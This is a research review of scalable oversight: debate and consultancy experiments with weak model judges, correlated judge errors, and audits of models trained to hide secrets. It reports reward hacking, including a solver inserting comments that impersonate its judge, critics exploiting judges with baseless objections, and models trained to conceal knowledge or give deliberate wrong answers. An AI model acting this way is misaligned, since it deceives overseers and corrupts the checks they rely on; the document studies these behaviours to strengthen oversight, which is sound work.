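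A third version, in which the debaters could read the explanation but not quote it, would help separate the explanation's two effects. The judge would then see no quotations verified by software. If debate still helped, the debaters' knowledge would be enough to produce the benefit. If debate no longer helped, the benefit would have come from the verified quotations, which Kenton and colleagues think may be unrealistic for people overseeing a superhuman model.

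### Advisers who choose their own answer

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting even an untrusted model choose which answer to defend, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Roger intended this to reveal what a model believes on questions where it knows more than people do, and did not expect it to catch the model's own mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy without running new sessions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the consultancy sessions in which it defended the answer it had given. Its direct answers were correct on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 percent of those without one, and 71 percent of those with images.

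The judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Let *c* be the share of the adviser's answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts. Then

judge's accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*)

If the adviser is right 84 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of its answers regardless of whether they are correct, the judge is right 77 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if it accepted every answer. Rejecting some answers improves the judge's accuracy only if it rejects wrong answers at more than *c* / (1 − *c*) times the rate at which it rejects correct ones, where *c* is the adviser's accuracy. Here that threshold is 5.25 times.

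In a comment on the online summary of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that weak judges in the first published results would have scored higher by simply trusting the adviser. The team checked its code and found that the code had selected sessions by the judge's answer instead of the adviser's. After the team fixed the error, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro answering alone. If they also accepted right and wrong answers equally often, they must have accepted nearly every answer.

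People can behave in much the same way, as the lay researchers whom Recchia and colleagues studied did with GPT-4's answers.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and an opponent takes the other side. Judges followed the first debater less often than they followed the consultant in open consultancy. They were slightly less accurate when the first debater's choice was correct and much more accurate when it was wrong. Since the choice was usually correct, the weaker judges were less accurate overall with open debate.

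Which method is better depends on the use. Someone who only wants an answer could skip the judge and ask the strong model. A developer who trains the model on the judge's verdicts needs correct answers to receive more reward than wrong ones, which won't happen if the judge accepts both equally. Open debate is somewhat less accurate, but its verdicts distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Results from open consultancy also show that experiments that assign the wrong answer can overstate how well judges catch a model's own mistakes. Judges were about equally good at accepting correct answers in both forms of consultancy, but they caught fewer wrong answers when the adviser had chosen them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an assigned wrong answer may concern an easy question. In one session with an assigned answer,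 Gemini 1.5 Pro had to argue that an AI program beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge, another copy of the model, asked which program and which player. The adviser eventually named a program called Handtalk but gave no opponent or source, and the judge rejected the claim.

### A gap made of several abilities

Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman models will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. In their view, the gap in an experiment should ideally come from several of these abilities, not from information alone. They also doubt that debaters have much to gain by exposing each other's errors in hidden-text debates, since extra rounds did not help judges of QuALITY debates.

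That doubt remained in their own tasks without a hidden text, where cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. When they read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, they attributed 11 of the mistakes to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge did not use it.

PrOntoQA should suit debate well because its problems consist of short statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and each step follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. The mathematical case for debate assumes a judge who checks steps without error, but here a judge as capable as the debaters misjudged some steps. But the 12 debates were all failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often a judge makes good use of a correct objection.

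Failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In 6 of 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two others, the honest debater argued poorly, and in two more, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge toward an incomplete part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical mistake, and in the last, the dispute needed outside information to resolve. At least half of these errors therefore reflect problems with the questions more than the gap between judge and debater.

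The skill of the debaters also mattered less without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with four attempts per argument, compete in single-round debates. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when there was a hidden text, but both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less when there wasn't. They suggest that a judge depends more on the debaters when it can't see the evidence, and that the strong trend Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY may not carry over well to other tasks.

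The drawback of a gap in general strength is that nobody knows exactly what it consists of. If GPT-3.5 misjudges a science debate, it may lack a fact, lose track of the argument or misread the instructions. To create a control condition, an experimenter can show the judge a hidden story but can't make GPT-3.5 as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The stronger model can, however, serve as a separate judge.

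Later studies have varied strength more systematically. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modeled its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, and rated the judge and the model trying to mislead it across a range of general ability. The judge's performance rose with general ability, while the misleading model's stayed constant. The paper describes this as promising because a model that specializes in oversight might be able to compete with an extremely persuasive opponent. But it assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Work from 2026 on code and logic, summarized in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability, which is consistent with Gemma 7B's results.

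### Untrained judges and honest debaters

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate, partly because their judges had not been trained to judge. Developers train and test language models largely on answering questions directly and less on assessing disputes between other models, so the comparison may have favored the judge working alone. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either had no effect on their accuracy or reduced it, which fits this explanation. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then followed their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters.

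The GPT-3.5 follow-up tested the proposed remedy of training the judge on debates. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge was no more accurate with any of the debaters than a judge who saw no debate. The positive result in the follow-up's title came after training the judge on GPT-4o's debates. Training on debates by debaters of widely varying skill did not work, and GPQA had too few questions to train on.

The debaters, like the models that Khan and colleagues used, had learned to be honest and may have been poor liars. Poor lying should make debate look more effective than it is, while the judges' inexperience should make it look less effective. We can't tell from the study which effect was larger. Kenton and colleagues would like to repeat it with models trained only to be helpful.

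Kenton and colleagues also did not train any debater to win, although the theory predicts accurate verdicts only after such training. As a rough substitute, they let debaters pick the best of four arguments. This seemed to make the debaters more persuasive but did not make the judges noticeably more accurate, which the researchers call a mildly negative sign.

### Mistakes in common

Two language models may have learned from much the same text, whereas a person and a language model learn in different ways. A weaker model can therefore be a poor check on a stronger one even if it is fairly accurate.

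Suppose a strong model gets 15 of 100 two-choice questions wrong and a weaker judge, working alone, gets 25 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will be right on about 11 of the strong model's 15 mistakes. If the judge makes the same 15 mistakes and 10 more of its own, it will be right on none of them. The judge is 75 percent accurate in both cases, but only in the first does it have any independent knowledge it could use to correct the strong model.

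Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Pairs agreed substantially more often when both models were accurate overall, or when they shared a developer or basic architecture.

Judges also tend to favor models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between the scores judges gave other models and those models' similarity to the judge. The relationship remained after the study controlled for accuracy, which matters because better models might both resemble a good judge and deserve higher scores. Similarity had a larger effect on models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, which researchers often use as weak judges.

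This preference matters less in a debate between two copies of one model, since both sides write in the same style. It could make a judge trust a lone adviser more, and it can distort comparisons between different debaters. Kenton and colleagues noticed that both of their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, and they speculate that the judges preferred models from their own family.

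Three of their four judges came from Google, as did the main debater. The fourth, GPT-3.5, was the only judge that debate significantly helped on the tasks without a hidden text. Perhaps its mistakes overlapped less with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it had more to learn. This is only a guess, based on one non-Google judge and a *p*-value of 0.037, but an experimenter could test it by pairing each debater with equally accurate judges from several developers.

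Using a panel of judges does not remove shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the usual formula is

equivalent number of independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten judges then provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise that number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28 percent of their comparisons between two systems showed a significant difference only when they ignored the judges' shared errors.

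Judges of a different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that their errors coincided, even when the judges came from different companies. The data could not distinguish between the possible causes. The judges may have learned similar assumptions in training, or they may all have read the scoring rules too literally. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct scores.

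Training that the judge and debater share can bias an experiment in a direction that is hard to predict. A judge that shares the debater's misconceptions will miss errors that a person might catch. But it may follow the debater's reasoning more easily than a person would, or already know the answer. Carro and colleagues selected their model judges partly by benchmark scores, but most of those judges knew the answers before any debate. A judge that is weaker than the debater on general benchmarks may be almost as capable on the questions in the experiment.

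Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of questions with trusted answers before relying on their verdicts. An oversight experiment already has such answers, so researchers could report how often the judge, working alone, is right on the questions that the stronger model gets wrong, and compare this with the same figure for people.

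## Smaller models judging visible code and puzzle answers

The nine-task study suggested that a judge can be too weak to learn from a debate or too strong to need one, but only two of its judges fell between those extremes. To find out how large the capability gap can be before help stops working, researchers need to test more pairs of models and use tasks where the judge can see everything the debaters see.

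Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five such pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In a grid puzzle, the solver infers a rule from examples and must apply it to a new grid with every cell right.

A stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the answer and agrees or disagrees with it. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and the weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. The main comparison is with open consultancy, in which the proposer is the only adviser.

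Most of the answers are correct, so a judge who accepts everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore score judges by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of cases of some type that a judge catches with the share of its verdicts of that type that are right. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and wrong answers. If 60.8 percent of answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it catches no wrong answers. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100, with scores from the team's online summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

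| Debater / judge | Task | Problems solved alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
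| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three pairs that gained from debate, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and the later speeches added nothing measurable. Adding a second consultant, tested on the two Qwen pairs, did not close the gap with debate.

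The difference in solving ability does not explain which judges benefited. The models in the larger Qwen pair differ by 8.5 points and those in the gpt-oss pair by 8.7, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

### Better critics and judges who check

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them.

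The critics in the three successful pairs were better classifiers than their judges. In the two pairs where debate failed, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The stronger model in all five pairs was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to succeed.

The researchers reviewed transcripts that had ended in correct verdicts to see whether the judges had checked claims themselves. Judges in the successful pairs did at least some checking in 91 to 100 percent of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates, and the small Qwen judge in 67 percent of consultancies and 53 percent of debates. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to report that the two sides disagreed but not work out who was right.

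The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so no pair combines a good critic with a judge that doesn't check. The gpt-oss judge had little to learn from its critic, so it lost little by not checking. The successful judges may also have relied on their critics more than the verification rates suggest, since their scores with a critic were within three points of the critic's own. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop, but the team concedes in its online summary that the judges are likely just rubber-stamping.

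Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a law. A measure unrelated to debate would by chance rank all three successful pairs above both failures one time in ten, and the researchers also looked at other measures that did not fit. The two most capable debaters worked only on puzzles, so the kind of task may explain part of the difference between the successes and the failures.

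The online summary adds mathematics problems for three of the pairs, and these results complicate the picture:

| Debater / judge, on mathematics | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The gpt-oss judge scored 6.4 points higher on mathematics with debate than with consultancy, though it gained nothing on code. But it did just as well on mathematics when it saw only the answer. The proposer's defense had misled the judge, and the critic only offset that effect. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the answer alone.

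A commenter objected that macro-F1 favors debate because it rewards judges that accept and reject in more even proportions. The team replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points for the three successful pairs in the main experiment. The commenter also thought that because the critic is free to agree, the setup is an elaborate grading procedure rather than an adversarial debate. This second objection matters for oversight because the experiment does not include a critic that tries to mislead the judge.

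### Changing the judge and keeping the debates

An additional experiment with the larger Qwen pair tested the effect of gap size most directly. Elasky and colleagues kept every answer and speech but replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written them. The judge's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 with consultancy and from 83.3 to 83.7 with debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge could work out alone most of what the weaker judge had needed the critic for.

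Rewording the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own check. Without those instructions, the 35-billion-parameter judge scored 77.4 with consultancy, and the benefit of debate fell to 7.3 points. About half of the apparent gap in ability therefore came from the prompt. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more robust estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there may also depend on wording.

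### The gap as a number

Solving rates measure a gap on one set of problems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues put many judges and debaters on a common scale using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If *J* is the judge's rating and *D* is the rating of the debaters it faces, then

judge's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*) / 400))

Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance. A judge rated 400 points below the debaters has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 percent.

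Each model has one rating as a judge and another as a debater, both fitted to the results of the debates. It also has a general rating, taken from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to depend on general strength in three stages. Below some minimum strength *g*₁, a model can't play properly, and small improvements don't help, much as a toddler loses every game of chess. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line:

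rating in the game = lowest rating + slope × (*g* − *g*₁)

Above *g*₂ the line is flat again because no further improvement is possible. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, no matter how intelligent they are otherwise.

On TruthfulQA, QuALITY and logic puzzles, stronger models were better judges but no better as debaters. On BoolQ, general strength made little difference to either role. If stronger models don't debate any better, the size of the capability gap matters less than the judge's ability.

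Engels and colleagues report a 51.7 percent success rate for debate at a gap of 400 points in general rating. This is far above 9 percent because a higher general rating gives the debaters little or no advantage in the debate. The figure is for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. If the debaters' performance does not improve at all with general rating, one step is best, since the first judge's task is equally hard either way and each added step can fail.

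A rate of 51.7 percent is still poor. If success means choosing the correct answer from two, as in the nine-task study that inspired the game, guessing would succeed half the time. The ratings also come from users' preferences, which reflect style as well as ability.

### Whether middling gaps are best

Carro and colleagues discuss the proposal that debate works best when the capability gap is moderate. The pattern in the nine-task study fits this proposal, and the experiment with the stronger Qwen judge supports its implication that debate works less well when the gap is small.

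In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that a judge with no ability of its own can only guess between two debaters who never concede, so its accuracy falls toward 50 percent on a choice between two answers. They propose letting the two advisers change their minds and search for the point on which they disagree. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with standard debate. But when the advisers agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mostly on the advisers, and the method works across a wide gap largely because the judge has less to do. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers reason in good faith and say that the method is no safer than debate if they don't.

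The figures from Carro and colleagues only partly fit the middling-gap proposal. Among model judges with no instructions about what to believe, debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2. The three small open models all became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that these models were too weak to evaluate the arguments, and that Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy also fell, may have been too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5.

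However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy on these questions, about 85 percent, so they were about equally far from the debater. Yet debate moved their accuracy in opposite directions. General ability doesn't explain this either. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger, so if Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater, GPT-5.2 should have been even closer. The results for human judges are also hard to reconcile with the proposal, because people benefited from debate even though Carro and colleagues presume they had the largest gap of all. They call their interpretation tentative, partly because people and models differ in more than ability.

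In the five pairs tested by Elasky and colleagues, gains did not peak at middle-sized gaps. The two widest gaps in solving ability, 50 and 32 points, went with large gains, while a gap of 13 points went with none, and the judge in that pair was the smallest of the five. This suggests that a judge needs a minimum level of ability, which depends on the task, and a critic who knows something the judge doesn't. A gap of a given size can therefore be easy or impossible to overcome, depending on the judge's ability.

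### Training against a weaker judge

Training can also help separate the effect of the gap's size from the effect of the judge's ability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained small models, without debate, to get their solutions to school mathematics problems accepted by a fixed model judge. Wang then measured how many wrong answers the judge came to accept, as a share of those it would have rejected at the start. Changing the judge affected this share much more than changing the trained model. For a trained model with half a billion parameters, the share eventually reached 98 percent with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 82 percent with one of 3 billion and 37 percent with one of 7 billion. For a trained model three times as large, the figures were 97, 65 and 41 percent.

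Training speed pointed the same way. The smaller model with the 3-billion-parameter judge reached a set level of deception 3.5 times sooner than the larger model with the 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the first judge had the bigger advantage over its model. But Wang tested only 12 combinations and could not formally separate the two explanations. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas oversight researchers worry about judges that are smaller than the models they oversee.

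In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The judge did not change during training and could solve 66.7 percent of the test problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that and soon passed it.

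In ordinary AI feedback, the judge reads a solution and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of "correct" votes. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic that attacks the solution before the vote and is rewarded with the share of "incorrect" votes. Neither reward uses the answer key. A third run rewards the solver for correct answers and serves as an upper bound.

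With ordinary feedback, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. The ceiling was 77.3 percent, so debate recovered

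(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

of the gap between the two kinds of training. Two points is a small gain, and the ceiling rests on a single run. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attach more importance to the lack of decline, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Part of that stability may come from slower training. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will take longer to learn to deceive a judge. But slow learning alone would not explain the higher peak, and the late solutions in the debate runs lacked the impersonation that appeared under ordinary feedback. A run with ordinary feedback at the lower learning rate would show how much the critic contributed.

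The researchers then widened the gap by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster under ordinary feedback. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with one critique. The normal judge had gained nothing from the extra turn, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals don't change verdicts. Additional rounds may matter only when the judge can't work through the problem alone.

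The arguments were still often bad. The critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote accusations in capital letters when facing the weakened judge, and the solver replied in the same style. Accuracy improved anyway, presumably because a sound solution was easier to defend.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their debater had nearly mastered before training, so they had to limit the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

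A solver can improve while its judge gets worse because training compares the solver's answers with one another. In a hypothetical case, the critic gets the judge to reject 90 percent of correct solutions and 98 percent of wrong ones. If 80 percent of the solutions are correct, the judge is right only 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.98, or about 28 percent of the time. But a correct solution is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for being correct. A developer who wanted a better solver might accept this, but an overseer who relied on the verdicts to decide which answers to use could not.

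The Google DeepMind critic behaved similarly at first. It wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The reward for winning overrode its instructions to confirm correct solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues corrected this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without a restriction like this, a trained debater will exploit the judge by default. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge who could not have found it alone.

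## Models trained to keep a secret

Judges of visible code and puzzles can study the same material as the debaters. Overseers can't do this when a model has private knowledge, meaning something it knows that they cannot look up or be shown. When training has put a fact into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, an experimenter has no document to hand over and a debater has none to quote. The overseer also may not know what to ask. The judge of a story debate is given a question, but an overseer who doesn't suspect that a chatbot has worked out the user's gender has no reason to ask about it.

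Researchers who study this gap usually train the secret into the model themselves, so they know the right answer and can score anyone who tries to find it.

### A word, a gender and an instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

- The forbidden-word model plays a guessing game. It learned from 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it. One hint mentions that alchemists dreamed of making the substance from lead. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it.
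- The gender model learned from 500 questions that users ask about themselves, with answers that fit only women or only men. On daily iron intake, for example, the answer is 18 milligrams in one version and 8 in the other.
- The hidden-instruction model receives an ordinary question along with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. It learned from about 43,000 examples to follow the instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing it.

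Each training set also included examples of the model refusing to reveal the secret. After training, the models used their secrets about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt.

The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for and shown one exchange with the secret-keeping model. It had one guess at the word, chose between two options for the gender, and had five guesses at the instruction. For the instruction, Cywiński and colleagues picked an auditor that cannot decode Base64, since decoding would have solved the task immediately.

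Some auditors had no access to the secret-keeping model's internals but could control how it produced text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that the secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant's role.

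Other auditors received readings of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One tool, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and lists the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Another lists the words whose internal representations are most similar to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits the activations into features with descriptions such as "references to precious metals". The table shows the auditors' success rates with the most successful reading for each secret. For the instruction, it instead shows similarity scores for the best of the five guesses.

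| Questions and help for the auditor | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no help | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary questions, activations | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct questions, no help | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct questions, activations | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Direct questions, prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Direct questions, model writes the user's turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

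With ordinary questions, such as requests for a hint, readings of the activations helped uncover all three secrets. Readings from the original models, which had no secret, were useless or misleading for the word and the gender. They helped slightly with the instruction, probably because the original model could already decode some Base64.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the methods that needed no access to the model's internals worked best. For the gender, having the model write the user's turn closed 0.95 of the gap between the unaided auditor and perfect accuracy, compared with 0.74 for the best method that read activations. No method worked well on the forbidden word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language improved the results. Reading the activations seldom helped because a model can refuse to answer without representing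 the word.

The most useful way to read the autoencoder's features also depended on the secret, so an overseer who didn't already know the secret would not know which way to trust. With direct questions about gender, descriptions of the features succeeded 87 percent of the time and lists of words drawn from them 61 percent. For the instruction, the word lists succeeded 42 percent of the time and the descriptions 26 percent.

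*Activation Oracles* (2025) improved on these methods with a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This approach raised the success rate on the hidden instruction from 52 to 59 percent, still far below what prefilling achieved.

### Correct for Alice, wrong for Bob

A model can also conceal what it knows by giving wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contains Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepts a total whose first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models.

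They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. To imitate an overseer who can check only easy questions, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They compare this design to sandwiching.

Their measure is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so the share of the gap recovered is

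(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues report 0.75, presumably from unrounded figures. When the probe could learn from Alice's questions of every difficulty, the share was 0.89.

They also built a detector that learned only what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It scored 0.95 by the same measure at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. It did worse on three sets of questions where the models had hardly learned to treat Bob differently, which suggests that the detector was responding to more than the name.

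However, the design may favor the probes. The models had to keep answering Alice correctly, so training preserved their ability to work out the truth. A model that learned to deceive everyone might have less use for that ability. Probes were also more reliable on middle layers, where they usually tracked the truth, than on later layers, where they sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer.

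### Searching without knowing for what

In these experiments, the auditor or the probe is set up to answer a particular question. Marks and colleagues removed that advantage in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to score highly with the reward models used in training, and asking teams of auditors to find out what it was. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting features found with sparse autoencoders.

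An AI agent later tried the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded 13 percent of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. If the runs were independent, at least one of any four would succeed 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so the combined system probably discarded some correct findings.

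Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this from one model to 56. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods.

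The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know what kind of behavior to expect. It could make ten predictions and succeeded if any of them was correct. This scoring is generous because an overseer with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone. It found a concern for animal welfare, which was obvious from the model's answers, in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0 percent. It had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as a chat.

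The investigator's success depended more on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the models than on which tool it used. With the best tool, it succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0 percent, so its rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been only about 31 percent. Tools that read activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession. On harder models, these tools made little difference or made the investigator perform worse.

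### Traces of narrow training

Experimenters typically teach a model a secret after its ordinary training, using thousands of examples on a single theme. Training on one theme may leave traces in the model's activations that knowledge learned from varied text would not.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of finetuning in the activations of 33 models. They had trained 20 of the models themselves, on false facts, and the rest, including forbidden-word models, came from earlier research. They ran each model and its original version on the openings of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences in activations. The texts were unrelated to the secret, but the differences often revealed its subject. When the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about baking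 and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 used these differences to identify the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models, with at most five exchanges per model. It identified the subject for 82 percent without asking the models anything. An agent that could only chat with the models reached 39 percent with 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. Finding a trained-in secret this way is therefore little evidence that an auditor could find knowledge a model acquired in ordinary training.

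Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Removing the trace from three models made all three worse at predicting their training data and two of them better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, even with one unrelated text for every ten on the theme. When the amounts were equal, agents on average discovered no more than the general subject. But mixing also made one Llama model learn the intended false facts less well.

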